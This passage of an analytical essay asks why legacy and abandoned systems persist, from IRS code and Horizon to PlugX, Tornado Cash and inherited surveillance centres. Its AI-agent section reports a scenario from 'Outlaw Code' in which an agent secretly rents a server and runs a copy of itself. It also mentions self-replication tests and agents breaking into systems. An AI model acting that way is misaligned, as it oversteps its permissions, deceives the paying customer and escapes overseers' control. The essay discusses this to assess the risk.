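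Old data also causes trouble when a system is replaced. If clerks in the 1970s entered 99 when they didn't know the month of birth, and the old program treats 99 as unknown, a new program that accepts only months 1 to 12 will reject those records. The IRS found similar problems. Some inconsistencies in the format of the file's data did no harm in daily use but stopped the new engine from producing the same results as the old one.

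Operators usually run the old and new systems side by side before they trust the new one. The IRS planned to begin this stage in April 2024, once its new engine had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. When the project team saw that it couldn't meet that condition in time, the IRS decided to start anyway and fix defects along the way. Parallel running would end in December, so the engine would face its first peak tax season only after it had taken over. The team also had to compete for computer time with the system it was replacing, and staff had to keep the old file ready in case the new engine failed. Former IRS commissioner John Koskinen compared the work to having to "fix your plane while in flight" (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*, 2024).

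An operator may keep an old system running even after building a working replacement, and it pays for both until it retires the old one. The IRS began building a single system for managing taxpayers' cases in 2015 and had spent $634 million on it by September 2024. TIGTA (2025) found that the agency had not fully migrated and retired any of its old case systems, although the IRS lists one, Entellitrak, as retired in fiscal 2025.

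Fewer and fewer new IRS employees know the old programming languages and data structures, and the IRS says the employees who do know them are eligible to retire. These employees keep the old system running and can tell the replacement team what an odd result means. If they leave, the old system will be more expensive to maintain and riskier to replace.

The IRS has recently lost many technical staff for other reasons. It had 8,504 technology employees in October 2024 and 7,135 about a year later, according to FedScoop's *IRS faces inventory backlog, IT project delays this filing season, watchdog says*. FedScoop later reported a 42 per cent fall since the start of the second Trump administration. The IRS's system for individual paper returns was out of use for the first six weeks of 2026. Officials said nobody had ordered the necessary programming updates in time because the agency had lost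 experienced technology buyers. Changing a system can therefore depend on purchasing staff who have never read its code.

### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, has tried to replace its old software gradually. Around 2018 one of its officials told Federal News Network that the agency would break each large application into smaller pieces, convert them, and check the results against the old system's. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to move the agency's code off COBOL altogether, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language*.

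One of the agency's systems was 45 years old when GAO's 2019 review placed it among the ten most critical. In February 2025, the agency expected to finish modernising it in 2027 at the earliest.

Meanwhile the agency has kept changing what it does. In May 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) reported new phone technology in over 1,200 field offices and shorter waits. It also reported sending over 3.1 million payments, five months ahead of schedule, under the Social Security Fairness Act, which ended two rules that had reduced the benefits of people with certain public pensions. The payments matter more for premise 6, the claim that old rules stay in force. Whatever mixture of code and manual work the agency used, its old systems didn't stop Congress from abolishing the rules or the agency from making the payments.

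### Unused code at Knight Capital

Old code can also survive when nobody depends on it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Knight had a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the large one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to a different part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. After this change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders without limit, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

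In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

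Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg there too. This was a reasonable step for people who thought the newest code was the most likely cause. Knight had lost control of its own program for those 45 minutes, and by the time it stopped the program, the losses were so large that it needed emergency money from investors within days.

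No customer or colleague needed Power Peg, and anyone at Knight could have deleted it at any time since 2003. But deleting it would have taken some work and carried a small risk of breaking something else, while leaving it there took no work and seemed safe. An operator who makes that choice many times will end up with a lot of code that nobody uses or remembers, though most of it will never do any harm.

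### When replacement is worth the cost

The decision to keep a whole system is a larger version of the same choice. Suppose that replacing an old system costs $250 million, and that there is a 20 per cent chance the replacement goes badly wrong and costs a further $1 billion in wrong payments, repairs and delay. The expected cost of replacement is then $250 million + 0.2 × $1 billion, or $450 million.

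Suppose also that the new system saves $20 million a year indefinitely, even if the change goes badly at first. At the operator's discount rate of 5 per cent a year, this saving is worth $20 million ÷ 0.05, or $400 million, today. That is less than $450 million, so the operator keeps the old system.

| Invented case | Expected cost | Benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $450m | $400m | Keep |
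| Staff leave, and the risk of failure rises to 30% | $550m | $400m | Keep |
| Savings also rise to $30m a year | $550m | $600m | Replace |
| Starting figures, plus $10m a year of harm to outsiders | $450m | $600m | Replace |

The second and third rows show why it's hard to predict how staff departures will affect an old system. Departures make replacement riskier, which is a reason to keep the system. They also make the system more expensive to run, because the operator must pay more for the few specialists who remain, so getting rid of it would save more. An operator may feel the first effect years before the second, and so put off replacement while the risk steadily grows.

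In the last row, the old system does $10 million of harm a year to people outside the organisation, and a new one would end it. The operator doesn't pay for this harm, so its own figures are the same as in the first row and it keeps the system, even though replacing it would be better for society as a whole.

Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the first result. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the savings would be worth $500 million and the operator should replace the system. It should also do so at the original rate if the chance of failure were below 15 per cent. Real operators rarely know these numbers that precisely, and the savings are especially doubtful. For example, 24 projects that received money from a US government fund for modernising its technology were expected to save about $756 million in total. By December 2023 they had saved about $14.8 million, according to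 GAO, though some savings may not have arrived yet.

An operator can also improve its chances by replacing the system in pieces, as Social Security planned to. If ten pieces each cost $25 million and each carries a 20 per cent chance of a $100 million failure, the expected cost of doing all ten is still $450 million. But the operator can stop after one bad failure, or learn from it, and never has to risk the whole $1 billion at once. The drawback is that old and new parts have to work together for years, and somebody has to build and maintain the connections between them.

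Keeping an old system is often a sound decision, which is an objection to treating such systems as evidence of lost control. The operator in the first row of the table could afford a replacement, but it compared the costs and kept the old system because that was cheaper. It may have full control over that decision even if its staff don't understand large parts of the code. Old software can also be very reliable, because its users have had decades to find its faults. Public authorities have spent heavily on replacement projects and then cancelled them often enough to give a cautious manager good reason to hesitate.

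I think most of the systems in GAO's reviews fall on this side of the line.

Operators have kept these systems because they lacked money, time or urgency, and they finished 28 of 65 modernisations once they made the work a priority. The objection is weaker where a failure would be too large to risk, as it might be for a system that collects most of a country's taxes. It also doesn't apply to the last row of the table, where the decision is sound only for the organisation that makes it.

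### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. When Horizon showed money missing, many made up the difference from their own savings, and the Post Office prosecuted others. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Prosecutors benefited from a presumption in English law that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't, and sub-postmasters had no good way to get such evidence.

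In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, linked the scandal to possibly 13 or more suicides.

An operator's own calculation leaves out this kind of harm. If a bug created a false shortfall and a sub-postmaster paid it, the Post Office lost nothing. For years, its managers therefore had little financial reason to look for the bugs, let alone replace the system.

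The Post Office later tried to stop relying on Horizon and Fujitsu. It hired IBM to replace the branch software, but abandoned that project in 2016. In 2022 it gave up an attempt to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's. It then tried to build its own replacement, New Branch IT. The estimated cost rose from £180 million to about £1.1 billion before the Post Office decided to look for a product to buy instead. In 2025 it extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2027, which keeps Horizon in the branches through 2026.

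By then hardly anyone in British public life wanted to keep Horizon, so its survival is strong evidence that an operator who depends on a system can be unable to replace it for a long time, even when determined to. Thousands of branches need some system every day to take deposits, pay out cash and sell stamps. But the Post Office had stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence by about 2015, while still using the software. It could have stopped in 2001 at almost no expense, by treating a shortfall on the screen as a reason to investigate and not as proof of theft. The prosecutions were therefore a failure by people who were still in control, while the two failed attempts to replace Horizon are closer to a loss of control.

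## Abandoned and ownerless systems, and how long they last

Most software fails soon after people abandon it, so it outlasts its makers only if someone else maintains it. An old system that seems to run by itself usually has a staff and a budget. Horizon and the Individual Master File, for example, are still running because the Post Office and the IRS pay people to look after them. If both organisations closed tomorrow, their software would probably stop within months. A few systems, however, have kept going for years with no operator at all.

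### What a running system needs

A program needs a machine, and the machine needs electricity and occasional new parts. If the machine belongs to a hosting company, somebody has to pay the rent, and the company will usually suspend the account soon after a payment fails. Somebody also has to renew the system's domain name regularly. If nobody does, a stranger can buy it and receive whatever people send there.

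Many systems also need valid certificates, which are files that let other computers check that they have reached the right machine. Each certificate expires on a fixed date. Since March 2026, new certificates for public websites have lasted at most 200 days, and industry rules will reduce this to 47 days by 2029. Visitors to an abandoned website will therefore see security warnings within about seven months, unless a program renews the certificate automatically.

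A system that exchanges data with other systems also needs the agreed data formats to stay the same. If a bank changes the format it accepts for payment instructions, an abandoned payroll program will keep using the old format and the bank will reject every payment.

Programmers call this kind of decline software rot. The code stays the same, but its surroundings change until it no longer works. Some early computer games used the processor's speed to keep time, so they ran too fast to play on later machines. Software rots slowly when its surroundings change slowly. A computer that controls one machine tool and has no network connection may need only power and spare parts for decades. A pension system is much more exposed to change because it exchanges data with many other systems.

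A system that fails in this way may keep running. If an abandoned pension program stopped receiving death records but was still connected to the bank, it would go on paying pensions to the dead. Nobody would have decided that it should, and it might take a long time for anyone to notice.

### The PlugX worm

PlugX is malicious software that gives its controllers remote access to other people's computers. The Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop one version, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. In 2020 the group released a worm, a variant that spreads by itself on USB drives. Infected computers regularly contact a server at a single internet address for instructions. The worm probably spread so widely that the server could not manage all the infected machines and the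 controllers gave up on it, SecurityWeek reported, citing an analysis by the French security company Sekoia.

Sekoia acquired the abandoned address in September 2023 for $7. Its analysts expected a few thousand infected machines to contact it, but they counted between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses a day, and more than 2.5 million over six months, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The number of infected computers may differ, because a whole office may share one address and a single laptop may use many over six months. Even so, the worm was still active almost four years after its release. SecurityWeek reports an average of 20,000 new infections a day.

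Nobody was keeping the worm running on purpose. The owners of the infected computers paid for the electricity, repaired the machines and kept them online for their own reasons, and most didn't know the worm was there. The worm doesn't fit easily into any of the three kinds of persistence, because nobody depended on it, its controllers had left a way to delete it, and it wasn't resisting a shutdown, since nobody was attempting one. Like the unused code at Knight Capital, it survived mainly because the people who could have removed it didn't know about it.

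The worm kept spreading and calling in after it had stopped being useful to its makers, who could no longer receive stolen information through the server they had given up. Sekoia's report *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) put "dead" in quotation marks when describing the network of infected machines, because anyone who intercepted the server's traffic, or took over the server as Sekoia did for $7, could put those machines to new malicious uses.

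*Outlaw Code*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that term for "software that no human can turn off" and gives the example of a network of infected computers whose controller is in jail. But people may still be able to turn off a network that has lost its controller. After the PlugX worm lost its controllers, Sekoia found that it would delete itself on command, so people could still turn much of it off.

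Sekoia left the decision to send the command to national authorities, because sending it would have altered strangers' computers in more than 170 countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the worm remotely, and ten went ahead. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the work. France also offered the removal method to partner countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency, according to Security Affairs.

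The campaign sent 59,475 removal instructions to 5,539 internet addresses. In the United States, the FBI first tested the command to make sure it wouldn't damage anything else. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025, and deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. The American and international counts use different units and may overlap, but both are much smaller than the 90,000 or more addresses that had been connecting every day.

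The command also can't reach a computer that is offline or a USB drive in a drawer, and one such drive could infect a clean machine again. Once the legal work was done, the authorities could shrink the worm's population considerably at little expense, but nobody can be sure that the last copy is gone.

### Tornado Cash

Mustang Panda seems to have lost control of PlugX by accident, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control deliberately. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, that makes payments hard to trace. Every transfer on Ethereum is public, so anyone who can link an account to a person can follow that person's money. A Tornado Cash user puts a fixed sum, such as 100 units of Ethereum's currency, into a shared pool and receives a secret code, which can later be used to withdraw the same sum to a different account. If thousands of people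 use the pool, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

The developers, who included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, uploaded the programs in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants to give up that control, according to the appeal court's opinion in the later sanctions case (Willett 2024, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). Afterwards nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the programs, including the pools.

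Some optional parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. Users pay a network fee to withdraw money, and paying it from a known account may reveal the link that the pool was meant to hide. Third parties called relayers will pay the fee for a commission, and one of the changeable programs keeps a register of them. People who hold a Tornado Cash token can vote on such features, but not on the pools, through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes on a blockchain.

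Some users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. One wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out. North Korean hackers also used the pools to launder stolen money, and on 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

Sanctions usually work because a bank or company obeys an order to freeze somebody's property, but nobody could freeze the money in Tornado Cash's pools. As Willett noted, the North Koreans could still withdraw their money, while law-abiding Americans had to ask the Treasury for a licence to recover theirs. Some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's records left out Tornado Cash transactions, but others included them, so users faced delays rather than a shutdown.

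Six users sued, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from it. Since nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, they weren't property and the Treasury had no power to block them. The judges accepted that the Treasury had good reason to worry about money laundering, and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

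The law firm BCLP pointed out that the ruling may not help the many DAOs that keep some control over their services. This gives developers a reason to destroy any emergency switch, because keeping one gives the government something to sanction, and a program is better protected in law if nobody can correct it. But without the switch, developers lose a way to stop criminals from using their program.

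The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. It cited the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to the law firm Steptoe. The removal covered the website and the programs but not Semenov, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The Fund campaigns for this kind of software and welcomed the decision.

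Prosecutors have had more success against the developers than the Treasury had against the code. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months; he appealed. American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in 2023. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, and Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

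None of this affects the pools, which anyone can still use in 2026. They are about the clearest real example of a system designed to persist, but like PlugX, they don't maintain themselves. Thousands of people run Ethereum's computers because they earn fees from other activity on the network, and the pools benefit from their work.

Ethereum's users have also changed the record by agreement. In July 2016, most of them adopted new software that returned money a hacker had taken from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused and kept using the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Nobody can change the record without persuading most of a large and often divided community, and even then a copy of the old one may survive.

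### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that the country could retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and, on poor evidence, describe it as a machine that would destroy the United States with no human involved.

The general design of the Soviet system Perimeter is fairly well documented. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Hoffman relied partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below, in case ordinary communications had failed. The Soviet military tested this in November 1984 and put the system into service in early 1985. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev,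 the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

Most of what is known about how the system would reach a decision comes from the recollections of a few insiders. In Yarynich's account, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the general staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch the rockets. Hoffman reports that designers considered a version without these officers, but that the Soviet leadership didn't adopt it. Some press accounts still describe the system as fully automatic. Outsiders can't check what Russia has changed since the 1980s, and a government may not mind if its enemies believe such a system is fully automatic, since that is more frightening.

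Perimeter has outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades, but it was never abandoned. Russia's armed forces took it over and still maintain it, because they want roughly what its makers wanted. It was designed to act after its makers' deaths, but it would have to act within hours of them. Without crews and engineers, the rockets and bunkers would probably be useless after some years.

### Companies without human members

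Most unattended systems aren't maintained by an army or run on a blockchain, so somebody has to pay their bills. A program ordinarily can't sign a contract or own money, but the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in articles published in 2014 and 2015 that existing company law might let software do both through a company, without any new law on the rights of machines.

Bayern proposed putting a program in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of firm whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC with herself as the only member and writes an operating agreement, the firm's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She then transfers money to the company and resigns, leaving it with property and the power to make contracts but no members. A model statute that several American states have adopted would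 normally dissolve the company after 90 days without a member, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. Another possibility is to set up two companies that own each other.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, largely accepted the legal argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and thought the result dangerous. A company of this kind would have no human owner to punish, so ordinary penalties might not deter it from crime. He doubted that governments would prevent such companies, because states and countries compete for registration fees. If one banned the arrangement, its users could register somewhere else. Many registries also didn't ask who controlled a company, so officials might not know which ones software was running.

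In a 2018 reply, the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures wrote them assuming that every company would have people running it, and a judge would be reluctant to read them as allowing a company with nobody in it. That reluctance seems likely to me, at least in the first case that causes any trouble. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and no company of this kind seems to be well documented.

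A company also has to file reports, pay taxes and keep an agent who can receive legal papers, and registries strike off companies that don't. Banks want to know which people are behind an account. Software could hire an accountant and a lawyer to do much of this, as many human owners do, but these people could refuse or report what they saw.

The company could cover its costs without earning money from customers if its founder left it enough to invest. If it had $1 million returning 3 per cent a year after inflation, it could spend $30,000 a year indefinitely, which is enough for a rented server and some modest professional fees. It would still rely on people for its upkeep, and would pay them out of this income.

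### How long an unattended system lasts

The systems that lasted had other people to maintain them, many copies, or both. The owners of infected computers maintained PlugX unknowingly, Ethereum's operators maintain the Tornado Cash pools for the fees, and Russian crews maintain Perimeter on purpose. PlugX and the pools also exist on thousands of machines, so losing any one of them hardly matters. The original objection describes a single server in a cupboard, which has neither advantage. These examples are also famous because they lasted. Nobody has counted the abandoned systems that failed in their first year, but there must be many.

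Automatic repair can greatly extend the life of an abandoned system. Suppose that independent causes, such as a dead disk, an unpaid bill or a changed interface, together produce an average of 0.5 failures a year, and that this rate stays constant. If nobody repairs anything, the system's mean life is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 years. If a program repairs 90 per cent of the failures, only 0.05 a year are fatal, and the mean life is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years.

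| Invented case | Fatal failures a year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.7% |
| Automatic repair of 90% | 0.05 | 20 years | 61% |
| Automatic repair of 99% | 0.005 | 200 years | 95% |
| Repair of 99%, plus a new risk of 0.1 a year that nothing can repair | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 35% |

If a repair program fixes 99 per cent of failures instead of 90, the system lasts ten times as long. The last row adds a risk that the program cannot fix, such as the hosting company closing or the police seizing the machine. Even a small risk of this kind soon matters more than all the failures the program can fix, so the 200 years should not be taken seriously. Software rot also makes failures more frequent as the system's surroundings change, so assuming a constant failure rate overestimates how long old systems last.

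Adding copies that can't reproduce extends a system's life less than one might expect. With a thousand independent copies, each with a mean life of 2 years, the last one fails after about 15 years on average. With a million copies, it fails after about 29. But if each copy makes more than one new copy every two years on average, new copies appear faster than old ones fail and the population grows. PlugX grew this way for a time. The copies aren't really independent, however, since a single security update could remove a worm from most of the machines it had infected.

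### Whether AI agents could supply the upkeep

Engineers already automate some repairs. Programs renew certificates, restart other programs that have crashed and move work away from broken machines. These programs can only handle faults that somebody foresaw. If a bank announces a new payment format, a person has to read the announcement and change the code. An AI agent could perhaps do this too, which would remove much of the reason abandoned software fails.

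The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long. Later measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, suggest rapid progress. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

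The figure describes how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can run, so we can't infer from it that the model could look after a system for 16 hours, or that it couldn't do so for a month. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks don't test such long work well. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear measure of success, whereas an agent in charge of an abandoned system would have to notice by itself that something was going wrong. The measurement therefore weakens the February judgment but doesn't overturn it.

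I suspect that reliability is now a bigger obstacle than task length. Most upkeep consists of jobs that would take a person well under 16 hours, such as replacing a certificate or adapting to a new format. But an agent that succeeded at only half of them would only raise the system's mean life from 2 years to 4. An agent could also shorten the system's life. If it repaired 90 per cent of failures but made a hundred changes a year, and one change in a hundred broke the system beyond the agent's ability to repair, it would add one fatal failure a year. The system would then last less than a year on average, compared with 2 years without the agent.

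The agent would need upkeep too. Many agents use a model that runs on an AI company's computers. These companies charge for the service and regularly withdraw old models. When a company withdraws the model an agent uses, the agent would have to switch to a new one, which might behave differently. It could avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, but then it would need expensive hardware.

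An agent without an owner or an endowment would also have to earn money to survive. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025 with *Project Vend*, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because it gave too many discounts and sold some goods below cost. Loss-making weeks became much rarer in a second phase with newer models and better tools. This is some evidence that an agent could cover a modest bill, but most customers were Anthropic staff, and the company's researchers were watching and could step in.

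Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, comes closer to an agent with its own money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and it later received cryptocurrency that was worth far more on paper. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, still supervised it and managed its funds. The laboratories' agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 also had operators who could stop them. Researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves to other machines, and some models have completed parts of the process under controlled conditions.

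There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent that has run for a long time with no owner and paid for its own computing. *Outlaw Code* describes two ways this might happen. In one, trading bots earn more than their servers cost and end up belonging to companies that nobody controls. In the other, an agent setting up a server for a careless customer secretly rents a second one and runs a copy of itself there. The customer notices the bill is twice what he expected but pays it anyway.

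The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a hosting company can't easily tell an abandoned agent from one that a quiet customer still uses. The agent wouldn't have to be clever or secretive to go unnoticed. A small business might set one up to answer emails, then close without cancelling the subscription. The agent would go on answering until the owner's bank card expired, perhaps three or four years later. The hosting company could switch it off in seconds, but would have no reason to check whether anyone still used it.

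## What happens to a ruler's systems when he falls

Whoever takes over a fallen ruler's government also takes over its computers, staff and budgets, so his systems seldom lack an operator. López Rodriguez thinks new democracies have no legal means of dealing with this inheritance. He calls the inheritance "executable legality", a term that covers both the rules inside running state systems, such as a platform that decides who qualifies for a benefit, and the political records those systems use.

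Lawyers have several ways of dealing with an old regime's statutes, but López Rodriguez argues that none works on software. Repealing a law doesn't switch off a running system, and there may be no law to repeal, because governments often introduce these systems by decree or buy them. Courts can keep an old statute but interpret it differently, as the Czech Constitutional Court did after communism when it accepted that the old laws still applied but held that the old regime's values did not. A scoring model has parameters rather than text to interpret, so López Rodriguez thinks a court can only let it run or stop it. Officials can also let a statute fall out of use by never applying it, but a running system applies its rules automatically.

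He expects many successors to keep the systems in good faith. An official who uses the old government's database to quickly get food to people believes she is helping to stabilise the country, and he thinks the arrangement lasts because of this sincerity.

The claim about courts is too strong. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a directive under which member states automatically screen air passengers' records, but read it narrowly, so that states could use the screening only against terrorism and serious crime and could not use self-learning software that changes its own criteria. Judges can do this because they give their orders to the people who run a system, and those people can change what data goes in and what happens to the results. An engineer still has to carry out the order, and if nobody understands the program well enough to change it, the court does face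 the choice López Rodriguez describes. His argument about courts therefore depends on premise 3, that nobody understands the systems well enough to change them anymore, and his essay doesn't show this for any of its cases.

### Venezuela's lists

The best measurement of how a political database affects Venezuelans predates Maduro. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government gave officials a list of several million people who had signed petitions to remove him from office. A program called Maisanta let officials look up individual voters. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the list to household surveys and found that, after the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

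Chávez told officials in 2005 to bury the list, but Venezuelans complained for years afterwards that some officials still used it. Copies were already in circulation, so even the government that made the list could not easily withdraw it.

Maisanta only partly fits the premise that people seeking power have automated systems carry out their rules. Officials used the program to look up who had signed the petition to recall Hugo Chávez, but they decided for themselves whom to punish, and some presumably punished nobody.

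The carnet de la patria, an identity card that Maduro introduced in 2017, connected political records more closely to benefits. Reuters found in 2018 that the Chinese company ZTE was helping to build the card's database and payment system. The database could hold a person's party membership and whether they had voted, alongside their income, medical history and state benefits. During that year's presidential election, government supporters set up booths near polling stations where voters could scan their cards, and many did, hoping for a bonus.

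This supports López Rodriguez's claim that the card links political data to food and benefits. His phrase "scoring systems that decide who eats first" goes further than the Reuters findings. Officials could use the records to favour supporters, but that isn't the same as a program that ranks households and allocates food by itself.

Venezuela is also a poor test of what happens when a ruler falls, because Maduro's vice-president replaced him and most of the people who ran these systems under Maduro kept running them. In November 2025, Maduro was still urging Venezuelans to use VenApp to report "everything they see and hear". The app later switched to taking earthquake reports without changing hands.

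Maduro's preferences could still outlast him in the data. If a local official left a family off a food list in 2018 because the mother had signed a petition, a later government might use that list as its record of who needs food. The family would still go without, and nobody in office would have chosen this or even know about it. That would be a real instance of premise 6, in which a maker's rules stay in force. The danger is plausible, but López Rodriguez gives no documented example.

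### Ecuador and Tunisia

ECU-911 combines Ecuador's emergency telephone service with a network of about 4,300 cameras. Chinese companies began building it in 2011 under President Rafael Correa. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police watched the footage and that a second feed went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following Correa's opponents.

The cameras passed intact to Correa's successors, but the intelligence agency that received the second feed did not, although López Rodriguez says that the network did. Correa left office at the end of his term in 2017, and his party's candidate, Lenín Moreno, won the election to replace him. Moreno soon fell out with Correa, closed the agency in 2018 and set up a new one. He had a good reason to keep ECU-911 itself, since Ecuadorians call it for ambulances. But the ambulance service did not depend on the intelligence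 feed, which a government could cut without affecting the rest of the system. People's dependence on one part of a system can therefore make it easier to keep another part that hardly anyone needs.

Tunisia departs from the pattern López Rodriguez describes. Under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the Tunisian Internet Agency ran filters that blocked critical websites. Tunisians called the censor Ammar 404, after the error message that appeared in place of a blocked page. Most of the blocking stopped when Ben Ali fell in January 2011. Within months, courts ordered the agency to block several Facebook pages and then pornography. The agency's new head, Moez Chakchouk, fought the pornography order, saying the agency lacked the money and equipment to carry it out. Tunisia's highest appeal court overturned the order in February 2012. The agency later opened part of its building as a public workshop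 named 404Lab.

López Rodriguez is right that proposals to revive the censorship soon appeared, but the people who had inherited the equipment didn't want to use it, and for some years their reluctance was enough to prevent a revival. The Tunisian state didn't give up surveillance, though. In 2013 it created a new agency to give criminal investigators technical help with telecommunications, and critics feared a return to the old practices. President Kais Saied, who took sweeping powers in 2021, has relied mainly on police and judges rather than filtering. His 2022 decree made spreading false news punishable by up to five years in prison.

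### Bangladesh's monitoring centre

In Bangladesh, the ruler's whole party lost power with her, and the next government publicly proposed abolishing the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), the surveillance agency she had used. The NTMC has the technology to tap any mobile phone in the country.

Sheikh Hasina, prime minister from 2009 to 2024, herself inherited the centre from an army-backed caretaker government. It began in 2008 on the premises of military intelligence, with money from mobile phone companies, and took its present name in 2013, according to the government account in DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Approves Telecom Amendment Ordinance 2025, Dismantles NTMC, Strengthens Privacy and Accountability* (2025). The legal power to tap phones dated from a 2006 amendment to the telecommunications law, which parliament passed when her main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist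 Party (BNP), was in government.

Hasina's government greatly expanded what it had inherited. EUAA's *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025) quotes a finding that the police, two intelligence services and the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), a security force that human rights groups accuse of many killings, had "extensive and unchecked access" to the centre's information. They needed no warrant. The Daily Star's *No illegal surveillance should be allowed* reports that the centre, the police and RAB spent more than 13.8 billion taka (well over $100 million) on surveillance equipment between 2016 and 2024.

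Hasina fled to India on 5 August 2024 after weeks of protests. The United Nations estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died in them. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus replaced her. United Nations investigators recommended dismantling NTMC. Its former chief, Ziaul Ahsan, is under arrest for crimes against humanity.

The interim government took until November 2025 to publish a draft law that would abolish the centre and forbid internet shutdowns (Dhaka Tribune, *Govt moves to abolish NTMC, outlaw internet shutdowns*, 2025). Officials then met at the home ministry to discuss it. Khan's *Officials debate abolishing NTMC* describes the meeting, based on accounts from people who knew what happened, and is the best evidence from any of these countries of why a successor keeps a system.

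Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the official in charge of telecommunications policy, wanted to close the centre and require a court's approval before any phone tap. Nearly all of the more than 15 officers at the meeting, who came from the police and other forces, wanted to keep NTMC in some form. The head of one agency asked how he was supposed to get a court order at two in the morning in an emergency. Another officer said that drug and smuggling cases often depend on immediate interception. The home adviser, who was in effect the interior minister, leaned towards the officers' view. Another meeting, due the next day, was likely to consider turning the centre into a research body under a new name.

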